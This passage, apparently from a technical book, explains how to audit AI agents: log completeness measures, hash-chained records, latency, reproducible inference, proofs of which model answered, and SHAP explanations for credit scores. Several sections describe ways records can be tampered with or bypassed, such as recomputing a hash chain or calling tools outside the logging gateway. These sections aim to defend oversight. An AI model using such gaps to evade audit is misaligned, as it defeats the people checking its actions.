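Nian and colleagues work out how good a record has to be from what a finished audit must contain. They write the audit's verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action, c its context, ν the finding that the action complied with a rule or violated it, r the component or person responsible, and σ the protection on the evidence. Each of the five parts depends on a different condition, and each condition has two measures.

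Suppose the lender keeps a poor log that records only the time and tool name of each successful tool call. The refund run has six actions that matter to an auditor: the policy retrieval, the delivery lookup, the blocked payment request, the approval request, the manager's answer and the payment. The last column shows how this log performs.

| Condition | Measures | The poor log |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each | 3 of 6 actions; 2 of 5 fields |
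| Lifecycle coverage | Share of the run's phases that are visible; amount of the run missing | 2 of 4 phases; 3 actions missing |
| Policy checkability | Share of rules the record can settle; delay before a violation can come to light | 1 of 4 rules |
| Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of chain recovered | 0 of 6 actions |
| Evidence integrity | Strength of protection, from level 0 to level 3; time needed to verify it | Level 0 |

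The five fields needed here are the time, tool, arguments, result and caller. The four phases are gathering facts, the blocked attempt, the approval and the payment. The four rules are that the agent must look up the delivery before paying, pay only into the customer's own account, never refund the same order twice, and get approval above £200. An auditor who has only the times and tool names can check only the first of these rules.

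The measures come in pairs because a log can score well on one and badly on the other. If the lender recorded all six actions but still kept only times and tool names, its coverage of actions would rise to 100%, but an auditor still couldn't tell the amount of any payment. A log that misses one phase in ten may be missing one step or a thousand.

A chain of responsibility runs from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. For the payment, it might run from the payment tool to the agent, then to the manager who approved it, and then to the customer. The poor log records only the tool.

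An organisation sets a minimum for each of the main measures and calls a run auditable if it meets them all. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on how to set these minimums. The lender could accept some gaps for ordinary lookups, but even 95% coverage seems too low for payments, because at one payment per run it would leave 500 payments a day unrecorded.

The framework also covers only rules that software can check, such as "this tool requires prior approval". However complete the record is, a person or another model has to judge whether the agent treated a customer fairly or disclosed something that could identify her, because both depend on the meaning of the text.

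### One missing field

A missing approval field leaves the approval rule undecidable, and Nian and colleagues state the general result as a proposition. Let F be the set of fields that a rule requires, and let R be the set of fields recorded across all the steps relevant to the rule. Software can decide the rule only if F ⊆ R. If any required field is missing from the record, the answer is "undecidable".

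The proof follows directly from the definition, and the paper describes the result as not deep, but its practical consequences are large. For the approval rule, F contains the amount, the approver, and the times of the approval and the payment. Suppose 5% of the lender's 10,000 daily runs end in a refund above £200. If the log omits the approver, the lender has 500 undecidable refunds a day, or 182,500 a year. Logging more of anything else would not reduce that number, but a 200-byte approval entry for each of those refunds would make them decidable and take up only 100 kilobytes a day.

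The proposition is slightly stricter than real audits require. A £50 refund complies with the rule whoever approved it, so an auditor can check it from the amount alone. An auditor may also find the manager's approval in an email, but then the lender relies on evidence outside the record, and someone has to search for it 500 times a day.

A blank approval field can mean either that nobody approved the refund or that the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues note that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase. In the refund log, the software should write "approval requested", followed by "approved", "refused" or "expired". If nothing follows "approval requested", that points to a recording fault, while a payment with no request points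 to a breach of the rule.

### Hash chains

An auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it. The usual method is a hash chain. For each entry e_i, the software computes a hash from that entry and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1), e_i)

A toy example shows how this exposes a change. H multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the new amount and keeps the last three digits. The log starts from a hash of 0 and records refunds of £120, £240 and £75.

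| Entry | Original calculation | Stored hash | After someone changes £240 to £190 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 0 + 120 = 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | 7 × 120 + 240 = 1,080 | 080 | 7 × 120 + 190 = 1,030, so 030 |
| 3 | 7 × 080 + 75 = 635 | 635 | 7 × 030 + 75 = 285 |

Someone has lowered the second refund to bring it under the approval limit. The auditor recomputes the chain, gets 030 where the log has 080, and knows that the log was altered starting at entry 2. Every later hash also fails to match. With a toy hash, it is easy to find a different entry that gives the same result. In practice, nobody can do this with the functions real systems use, such as SHA-256, which produces a hash of 64 hexadecimal characters.

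In Sharif's draft, each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the complete previous record, including the hash stored in it. The software puts each record into a standard layout before hashing it, because the same fields in a different order would give a different hash.

A forger who controls the whole file can still change entry 2 and recompute every hash after it. To prevent this from going unnoticed, the lender needs to keep the latest hash somewhere the forger cannot reach, such as with an outside timestamping service, or sign the entries with a protected key. Nian and colleagues rank the options on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries unnoticed, as in the lender's overwritable table of loan applications. Level 1 stops people from deleting or reordering entries, level 2 adds the hash chain, and level 3 adds signatures that an outsider can verify. Signing an old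 log does not repair it, because the signature can reveal only changes made after the signing.

In Sharif's format each run has its own chain, so deleting an entire run breaks no links in the other chains. The draft recommends storing a closing hash for every run in a separate system that accepts only additions, which would expose the missing run. For erasure requests under the GDPR, the software replaces an entry's content with a marker and keeps the original hash, so the chain still verifies. But someone could also use the marker to hide an awkward payment by labelling it an erasure request. An auditor should count these markers and check a sample against the requests customers sent.

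A hash chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded or an entry that was false from the start. If the agent pays a refund through a tool that bypasses the log, the chain is intact but the payment is missing from it. If faulty software writes "approved by manager" when no manager saw the request, the chain preserves the false statement. To find such errors, the lender has to compare the log with an independent source. Its bank statement lists every refund that left the account, so a payment that appears there but not in the log exposes a gap. The manager's login history can show whether she was at work when she supposedly approved the request.

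### What recording costs in time

Recording could slow the agent down. Nian and colleagues measured this with Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call, checks it against the organisation's rules, and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person. It also writes signed and hash-chained records. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A 20-step run with one call per step would take roughly 0.17 seconds longer. A typical model response takes between 1 and 30 seconds, according to the paper, so a customer would not notice the delay.

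False alarms are a bigger concern. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had selected, but it also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). If the refund agent made 200,000 calls a day, that rate would produce 2,400 false alarms a day. Six errors are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 2.6%, which would mean roughly 900 to 5,200 false alarms a day. These errors come from checking calls, not recording them, so the lender could record every call and check only payments.

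The same paper offers less direct evidence that agents in general are poorly prepared for auditing. A program called Agent Audit scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and reported 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. Nian and colleagues reason that a system with unchecked inputs is unlikely to produce trustworthy records. That is plausible, but the scan did not examine any records, and a project could have an excellent log or none at all, however secure its tools are.

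The number 617 may also be too high. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence category. A later version of the scanner, run on OpenClaw, produced 680 findings and automatically classified 615 of them as probable false positives. The researchers developed all three tools in the paper themselves, including the one for lost records described below, and have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system.

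### When the records are lost

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for example when someone has pasted it into an email and the log is gone. Nian and colleagues tested whether an auditor can still tell which agent wrote which part. Their method must be in place before the agents write. As each agent writes, the software uses a secret key to slightly shift its choice of tokens, and an auditor with the key can later detect the pattern.

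In tests with four to six agents working together, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. When the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, attribution at the level of whole agents fell to between 21% and 24%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. That may give an investigator a lead, but it is far too low to assign blame. The method recovers only authorship, so it cannot restore a missing approval or show that someone altered a record. A lender that rents its model probably cannot use the method unless the provider builds it in, because the method changes how the model picks tokens.

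### How much there is to store

An agent's log can grow quickly because the model rereads the whole conversation at every step. If a run starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions and each of its 20 steps adds 1,000 tokens of text and results, the model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 6,000 at the second and 24,000 at the last.

Saving everything the model reads at each step stores

20 × 5,000 + 1,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 290,000 tokens

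or about 1.2 megabytes at 4 bytes a token. Saving only what is new stores 5,000 + 20 × 1,000 = 25,000 tokens, or 0.1 megabytes. The gap widens with longer runs, because the full version grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At 100 steps it reaches 5.45 million tokens against 105,000, or 52 times as much.

To price the lender's 10,000 runs a day, we assume illustrative round numbers of $0.02 per gigabyte per month for plain cloud storage and $0.50 per gigabyte taken in by a searchable logging service. Actual rates depend on the provider, the region and how long the logs stay searchable.

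| | Everything at each step | Only what is new |
|---|---|---|
| Stored per day | 11.6 GB | 1 GB |
| Held after 180 days | 2,088 GB | 180 GB |
| Plain storage of those 180 days, per month | $42 | $4 |
| Searchable logging service, per month | $174 | $15 |

At these rates, even the wasteful method costs very little for a company that handles 10,000 disputes a day. If the logging service charged five times as much, the bill would still be under $900 a month. OpenTelemetry lists high storage costs among the reasons not to record content, but for text on this scale, privacy is a much better reason. Pictures would raise the bill, because a 2-megabyte photograph from every customer would add 20 gigabytes a day.

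If the lender saves only the new text at each step, the saved pieces may not add up to the text the model received, because some scaffolding shortens or summarises old text when a conversation grows too long. The lender can detect this by also storing a hash of the full text at each step. If the reassembled text gives the same hash, the auditor knows that it is exactly what the model received. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so 200,000 steps a day add 6.4 megabytes of storage a day.

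### Who changed the agent

A perfect record of the £240 refund would show which version of the agent paid it, but not who released that version or set the limit at £200. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose a second kind of record to capture this information. It follows a model from its training data through selection, adaptation and testing to release and use.

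In one of their scenarios, a bank's assistant answers questions about mortgages. Months after launch, a customer complains that it steered him to a product the bank's underwriters then judged unsuitable. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was live when the customer used it, which instructions and settings it had, who approved its release and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many companies, that information is spread across test software, configuration files and email threads.

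Ojewale and colleagues therefore want approvals and waivers (decisions to go ahead despite a known problem) recorded in the same log as the technical events, each with its reason and scope. If the lender released its refund agent before finishing the tests on damaged goods, the log should show who accepted that risk and for how long. They also published an open-source Python library that adds this kind of logging to common development software.

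Nian and colleagues point out that this kind of record covers events such as the start of training or the completion of a release, but not an agent's tool calls, retries and handovers. The two records hold different information about the same refund, and the version number connects them. If the agent changes but its version number does not, an investigator will look up the wrong release and find the wrong approval.

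Such a trail can also reveal patterns that no single run shows. In another scenario, an assistant drafts doctors' notes, and a hospital group later finds that follow-up care was late for a cluster of patients. The investigators want to know how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unchanged. Similarly, if the lender's managers approved 99.9% of refund requests within three seconds, each approval would look valid on its own, but together they would suggest that nobody was reading the requests.

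### Gaps between organisations

The lender's log can't include what happens inside another company's systems. When the agent looks up the missing desk, the log can record that the courier's system returned "not delivered", but not whether the driver entered that correctly. The same limit applies to a model that runs on its provider's servers.

Delegation makes these gaps harder to fill. Suppose the lender's refund agent asks a fraud-checking company's agent whether a customer is trustworthy. That agent chooses an add-on, which queries a data broker, and the broker discloses something it should not. The fraud company's log may show the query but not that the lender's agent prompted it, while the broker may not appear in the lender's log of the request at all. In the tests of Aegis, too, the records identified the component that carried out an action but only part of the chain that led to it.

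A May 2026 draft submitted to the IETF describes the same weakness in existing audit systems, which often record isolated events without consistently recording who delegated what, what the user intended or how permissions changed. It proposes passing identifying information along with each request, so that every company's log entry can refer back to the original one. In Sharif's format, an agent that hands over work records the other agent's identity, any limits on the task and a hash of the task description.

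These links only help if the other company keeps its records and will share them. The lender should settle that in the contract, including how long the vendor keeps its logs and how quickly it must produce them, because the vendor may have reasons to refuse after a dispute. According to Nian and colleagues, it is still an open research problem how several companies could reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing the whole record.

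Unregistered tools can leave gaps in the record even inside the lender. A gateway records only the calls that pass through it, but an engineer may connect the agent directly to a database, or an add-on may download and run a program from the internet, as one community-written add-on for OpenClaw did. Sharif's draft recommends listing the permitted tools at the start of every run, so that an auditor can compare the list with the tools in the log. This reveals an unlisted tool only if it left an entry in the log.

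The more reliable remedy is to give only the gateway the password to the payment system, so that an agent that bypasses the gateway cannot pay anyone. The lender can do the same for customer records and outgoing email, starting with the systems where an unrecorded action would do the most harm.

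## Running a decision again

Even with a complete record, an auditor has to take some of it on trust. The log may record that version 3 of the lender's scoring model gave an applicant 440, but the auditor can confirm this only by running version 3 again on the same facts. Rerunning a decision can also show whether the next customer with the same facts would get the same answer. Rerunning the scoring model is easy, because 400 + 120 − 80 makes 440 on any computer. Rerunning the refund agent can mean either replaying its stored outputs or recomputing them.

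In a replay, software feeds the stored model outputs and tool results back through the scaffolding without calling the model. An auditor could replay the run about the missing desk to check that the payment tool still rejects a £240 request with no approval. This costs almost nothing and tests the lender's limits and approval rules. It can't show whether the model would request the payment again, because the replay reuses the model's original request.

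To find that out, the auditor has to send the model the same text again and have it generate new outputs. The auditor should still use the stored tool results, because with live tools the agent might pay the customer a second £240 or find that the desk has since arrived. But the agent may take different steps in the new run. If it opens the customer's refund history, which it didn't read the first time, there is no stored result to give it. The lender then needs a copy of its database as it stood on the day of the original run, or the comparison has to stop there.

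### Why the answer can change

The random draw between tokens is the obvious source of variation, and the lender can remove this variation if it runs the model itself. The software derives its random numbers from a starting value, the seed, so saving the seed makes the draws repeatable. The lender can also set the temperature, which controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, to 0, so that the model always picks the most likely token. Even at temperature 0, the model's answers can differ between runs.

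The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 gives 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to 10^20, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) gives 0.1.

A language model adds up long lists of numbers to score each possible token. Suppose a model is deciding on a refund, its computer keeps three significant digits, and the score for "approve" is the sum of 1,000 and seven 4s. Adding from left to right, the computer rounds 1,004 back to 1,000 each time, so the total stays at 1,000. If it splits the list into two halves of four numbers, the first half still comes to 1,000 but the second comes to 16, and the total rounds to 1,020. If "decline" scores 1,010, this change in the order of addition switches the higher-scoring token from "decline" to "approve".

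The order depends on how busy the server is. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a graphics processor (GPU) with a single request may split each sum between several of its units to keep them occupied. With more requests, it can give each unit whole sums. In the toy example, the agent would approve the refund when the server is quiet and decline it when the server is busy. Real computers keep more digits, so this happens only when two tokens are almost tied. But the model chooses each token based on those it has already written, so one changed token can alter everything after it.

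Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which the company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

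Most of these differences are only in the wording, which wouldn't matter for a refund. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide a better guide to how often decisions change. In *Detent*, they gave a model 1,319 school maths problems under different server loads, and the load alone changed 33 of the answers (2.5%).

### The price of identical answers

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem with routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests the server is handling. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the first version of the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved version took 42 seconds, 62% longer than without the fix. Later that month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of 34%.

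SGLang and vLLM are two of the main open-source programs for running language models, and both now have a deterministic mode. A single setting turns it on in vLLM. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes the feature as in beta and lists tested models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss families, among others. The mode also works with random sampling if the request includes a seed.

Xin and colleagues measured both modes in November 2026, using two models spread over four GPUs. They also tested their own system, Detent, which keeps the faster routines but stops the server from switching between them as the load changes. The last column applies their figures to a reply that normally takes four seconds to write.

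| | Time per token, compared with normal | A four-second reply takes |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, deterministic mode | 2.83 to 10.3 times | 11 to 41 seconds |
| SGLang, deterministic mode | 1.59 to 6.34 times | 6 to 25 seconds |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times | 4.2 to 4.7 seconds |

These figures compare the modes with the standard 2026 engines on particular workloads, so they don't show that SGLang's mode has become slower since 2025.

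The usual fix also slows down customers who don't need it. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with 11 requests, only one of which had to be repeatable. Because all 11 went through the slower routines, the server's output fell by 56%. LLM-42 instead generates all tokens at full speed. For requests that must be repeatable, it then checks the tokens using a fixed order of addition and redoes any that fail. Zhao and colleagues pad every batch to the same size while the model is generating tokens, which raised output by 15% to 324% over the usual fix.

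The Chinese developer DeepSeek has gone further and built repeatable routines into both training and use, with "minimal performance overhead", according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The engineering burden of repeatability therefore seems to be falling quickly, although a lender that switches on the standard mode today may still find that its system runs several times slower.

### What the lender has to keep fixed

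A deterministic mode gives the same answer only on the same system. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes to the hardware, software version, number format or the way several GPUs share the work. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists similar settings that someone recomputing an output must match, including the batch size. A lender could log these settings for each request and recreate them for the few disputed decisions, instead of slowing down every request.

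| What to keep | If the lender runs the model | If the model is hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Text and tool results | Save them | Save them |
| Model | Keep a copy of the weights | Request a dated version and log the version that answers |
| Sampling | Save the temperature and seed | Save them, if the provider allows a seed |
| Software and GPUs | Keep the software; log the GPU type and number | Outside the lender's control |
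| Batch | Use a deterministic mode or log the batch size | Outside the lender's control |

A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which costs only $2.80 a month to store at the price assumed earlier. Keeping the right type of GPU available for several years is harder.

With a hosted model, the lender can't be sure which model it is using. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists changes that a provider could make to save money without telling customers. It could send some requests to a smaller model, store the weights less precisely, cut off part of the input, shorten the model's reasoning or reuse an old answer. If the provider did this only occasionally, customers couldn't detect it from the text alone. A dated version name in the log therefore shows only which model the provider claims to have run.

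Hosting companies also retire models. *Inkling-NVFP4*, a page from the hosting company Doubleword, covers a model that Thinking Machines released in July 2026. It already lists the model as retired and recommends a different one. This is only one model on one host, but it was available there for less than the six months for which the AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept. A lender could therefore have a complete log of a decision but be unable to run the model again.

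### Running the case many times

When an exact repeat is impossible, the auditor can still measure how often the decision recurs. Suppose the agent declined to refund £80 for a late delivery. The auditor gives the model everything it had read before the final step and runs that step 100 times. It declines 83 times and pays 17 times. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.83 ± 1.96 × √(0.83 × 0.17 / 100) = 0.83 ± 0.07

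so the agent probably declines such a claim between 76% and 90% of the time. The customer got the usual answer, but roughly one in six people with an identical file would have got the money. The lender may find that harder to defend than the decision itself.

The reruns show how the model treats the case now, but not what caused the original refusal. They may not even come from the same model, if the provider has changed it since. If only 12 of the 100 reruns had ended in a refusal, the auditor couldn't have told whether the customer had been unlucky or the model had changed.

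Detecting rare outcomes takes more reruns. The formula fails when every result is the same, because it gives an interval of zero width. After 100 identical results, the true rate of different outcomes could still be as high as about 3%. In the Feynman test, "New York City" appeared in 0.8% of answers, so someone who ran the prompt only 100 times would have had a 45% chance of missing it.

The auditor can also change one input at a time. Suppose the agent declines 83 times in 100 when the file includes a note that the customer claimed two refunds last year, and 41 times in 100 when the note is removed. The difference is 42 percentage points, with an interval of 30 to 54, so the note clearly affects the decision. The auditor then restores the note and changes the customer's name, and the agent declines 80 times. The difference is now 3 points, with an interval of −8 to 14, so the auditor can't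 rule out a sizeable effect of the name. Narrowing that interval to 3 points either side of the estimate would take about 1,300 reruns of each version.

This method can miss a cause when another is enough to produce the same decision. If a late claim and a missing photograph are each enough for a refusal, correcting either one alone changes nothing, and the auditor may conclude that neither mattered. Testing them together solves this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of factors.

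In the final step of a 20-step run, the model reads 24,000 tokens, so rerunning that step 100 times takes 2.4 million. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, that costs about $5. Rerunning all 20 steps 100 times would cost about $58 and would also show whether the agent might have gathered different facts. An organisation could afford either for a disputed refund, but not for all 10,000 runs a day.

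### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can show that the provider used the model it advertised, which a rerun can't. The provider publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights in advance, and later supplies a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced a given output from a given input. Anyone can check the proof without running the model.

In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) produced such proofs for a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. For a request of 4,096 tokens, the proof took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and cost 6.4 cents. For 16,384 tokens, it cost 28 cents. Proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Checking the proof for the 4,096-token request took 19 seconds on one core of an ordinary processor.

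At 28 cents each, proving all of the agent's 200,000 daily steps would cost $56,000 a day. Proving 300 randomly chosen steps would cost $84. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of steps, that sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The provider must not know in advance which steps the auditor will choose.

Rounding is also a problem for proofs, which require a calculation with exactly one correct result, so Solberg replaced the model's arithmetic with whole numbers. The converted model's most likely next token matched the original's at only 86.3% of positions in a test text. A proof about the converted model establishes nothing about the original, so a provider would have to serve the converted model to its customers. Sable's proofs also leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model entirely.

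Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion of them, according to Solberg, but by default each proof checks only one token. Song wants to keep the provider's normal arithmetic and prove a random sample of the calculations, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip almost half the computation on every response and still pass. A proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time.

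If a model's weights are public, an auditor can use an approximate check that needs fewer resources. *TOPLOC* stores a fingerprint of the model's activations, using 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. An auditor with the same model and text can recompute the activations and compare them with the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, this method detected every change of model, prompt or number precision, with no false alarms. The lender can't use it with a secret hosted model because it can't recompute the activations.

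Attested hardware is the more practical option there. A chip with a protected area measures the software loaded into that area and signs the measurement with a key that the server's operator can't read. The model only has to run once, while a proof needs dozens of times as much computation.

The customer then has to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and its defences against attacks that read secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Song rejects attestation for that reason. For an £80 refund, trusting a chip maker seems reasonable, and it is better than trusting only the provider. But an attested server can still add numbers in a different order when it is busy, so the same approved model could reach a different decision on the same refund an hour later.

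## Explaining the output of a scoring model

The lender's scoring model gives the same applicant the same score every time, so nobody has to rerun it to find out how often it would refuse her. If it refuses her, she may still want to know why. The lender can choose a model simple enough for people to read, or use a complicated model and explain its results afterwards with separate software.

### Models that people can read

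The formula 400 + 4 × income − 2 × debt is a small scorecard, a table of points that staff can add up by hand. A small decision tree is just as easy to follow. It might test whether debts exceed 35% of income, then whether income is below £32,000, and refuse applicants who meet both conditions. The explanation is the applicant's path through the tree.

Additive models are more flexible. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) gives their general form as

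f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …

where each f is a curve that the software learns from past cases. Income could add 4 points per £1,000 up to £50,000 and nothing after that, which a single multiplier can't express. A few terms may depend on two facts at once. The best-known modern version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), builds its curves from many small trees. To explain a score, the lender reads off the points that each curve gave the applicant. Those points are the calculation itself, so the explanation is exact.

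Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations should use only readable models when the stakes are high. If an explanation matched a complicated model in every case, a lender could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that matches 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and nobody knows which applicants those are.

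A model that closely imitates another model's scores may still rely on different factors. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model that imitated its scores, found that their model depended on race, and claimed that COMPAS did too. Rudin objects that COMPAS may not use race at all. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a program that used only those two could produce the same pattern.

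COMPAS requires more than 130 facts about each defendant. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their file. Rudin reports that a model with three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS.

Organisations can't always choose the model they use. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that if a system is old or inaccessible, its output can only be explained after the fact. A lender that buys scores from a credit agency is in this position. The paper also cites experiments in two areas of public policy in which readable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes.

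Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against explanations that imitate the model, like ProPublica's. Some newer methods instead calculate a precisely defined quantity from the model itself, and for decision trees they can do so exactly, though that quantity may not be what the applicant asked about.

### How much accuracy they give up

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict, at least for tables of meaningful facts such as credit files. The usual measure of a credit model's accuracy is the AUC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen customer who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and one AUC point is 0.01.

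Traditional scorecards probably lose some accuracy. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a 2015 comparison of 41 methods on credit data, in which ensembles, which combine many models, consistently gained 3 to 5 AUC points. Additive models seem to recover most of that. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the EBM averaged 0.9188 over 40 datasets, against 0.9174 for LightGBM and 0.9168 for XGBoost, two popular programs that combine many trees. The EBM's lead came from 16 artificial datasets. On the 24 real ones, the averages work out at about 0.908 for the EBM and 0.909 for LightGBM.

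*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard, provides a tougher comparison. Its creators reviewed 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks. The leaderboard uses chess-style ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means winning on about 91% of datasets. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the ratings from October 2026. The last two columns of the table below show each model's average gap to the best method on each dataset, and how often the ratings imply that it would beat the EBM.

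| Model | Rating | Gap to the best | Beats the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, similar to a scorecard | 988 | 34% | 18% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 21% | – |
| XGBoost | 1,359 | 18% | 65% |
| LightGBM | 1,411 | 17% | 71% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 4% | 98% |

LightGBM beats the EBM on most datasets, but usually only slightly. Kumo-Tabular is a foundation model for tables, a neural network that has learned general patterns in advance and applies them to new data. With such models available, choosing a readable model means giving up more accuracy than it did when Rudin wrote. The benchmark may overstate how accurate foundation models would be at credit scoring, because it leaves out data that change over time, and a lender must predict next year's defaults from past years' customers.

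Averages are also a poor guide to results on any one lender's data. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared readable methods on 79 yes-or-no prediction tasks and found that their ranking varied from task to task, although the EBM had a slight advantage. The lender should therefore train an EBM and a complicated model on its own records and compare them. If the difference is a tenth of an AUC point, the lender has little reason to accept a model it can't read.

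But a readable model doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) found in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* that different programs for training additive models can learn contradictory patterns from the same data while predicting equally well. Each model's scores can be explained exactly, but a refused applicant might have received a different reason if the lender had used different software. They also found that models using only a few facts could miss patterns and treat rare groups unfairly.

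### Dividing a prediction between facts

If the lender keeps the complicated model, the most common way to explain its output is with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are facts about the applicant.

Suppose a model predicts the risk that an applicant will default. The prediction is 0.10 with no facts known, 0.20 with only her income, 0.25 with only her debt, and 0.50 with both. Together, the two facts raise the prediction by 0.40. The contribution of each fact depends on which is added first, so the Shapley value averages it over both orders.

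| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Debt, then income | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.225 |

The shares sum to 0.40. On their own, her income would have added 0.10 and her debt 0.15. The other 0.15 appears only when the two occur together, and the rule splits it equally between them. The equal split is a reasonable convention, but it is not derived from the model.

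For n facts, the share of fact i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S of the other facts, |S| is the number of facts in that set, and v(S) is the prediction when only those facts are known. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With two facts, it is always one half.

A model normally needs every input, so it can't make a prediction from income alone. The software fills in the missing facts with values from other applicants, one applicant at a time, and averages the predictions. The 0.10 with no facts known is the average prediction for those applicants.

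*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced this method under the name SHAP. The paper proves that, among explanations that give each fact a number and add the numbers up, only one has a certain set of desirable properties. This proof, often taken as a reason to trust SHAP, settles only how to divide v(S), and the lender still has to decide how to fill in the missing facts.

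### What an explanation costs

Each fact can be known or unknown, so n facts give 2ⁿ possible sets of known facts, and each set requires one prediction. That means four predictions for two facts and about a million for 20. The fraud detector described earlier uses 87 facts, which would require 1.5 × 10²⁶ predictions. At a billion predictions a second, this would take almost five billion years.

Sampling avoids most of this work. The software draws some orders at random, reveals the facts one at a time in each order and averages what each fact adds. In the two-fact example, income adds 0.10 or 0.25 with equal probability, so averaging over 100 random orders would typically give an estimate within about 0.0075 of its true share, 0.175. Each further digit of precision takes 100 times as many orders.

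Decision trees allow an exact shortcut. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) presents an algorithm, known as TreeSHAP, that passes down each tree once, tracks what proportion of all the sets would end at each leaf, and adds up the results across trees. The work grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves on a tree and D the depth. The fraud detector has 250 trees of depth six, with at most 64 leaves each, so the formula gives 250 × 64 × 36 = 576,000, which is very little work for a computer.

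In a test for *GPUTreeShap* (2020), 40 processor cores explained up to 7,000 predictions a second for a medium-sized model. That is about 6 milliseconds per explanation on one core, well within the fraud system's limit of 200 milliseconds. If a 40-core server costs an illustrative $2 an hour, a million explanations cost about 8 cents. Eight graphics processors explained 1.2 million predictions a second. Computing time can still matter to very large companies. In *Fast TreeSHAP*, written at LinkedIn, Yang (2021) notes that explaining millions of cases can take up most of the computing time, and offers versions of the method that are 1.5 to 3 times faster.

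Other models generally have no such shortcut. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) proved that computing SHAP values exactly can be intractable even for logistic regression, the usual method behind scorecards. For a foundation model for tables, a lender would normally need to estimate them by sampling. With 87 facts, sampling 1,000 random orders of the facts takes 88,000 predictions, or 88 seconds at an assumed millisecond each. At $2 per hour of computing, that costs about 5 cents. A lender can easily afford this for a loan, but 88 seconds is too long for a card payment.

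### Correlated facts

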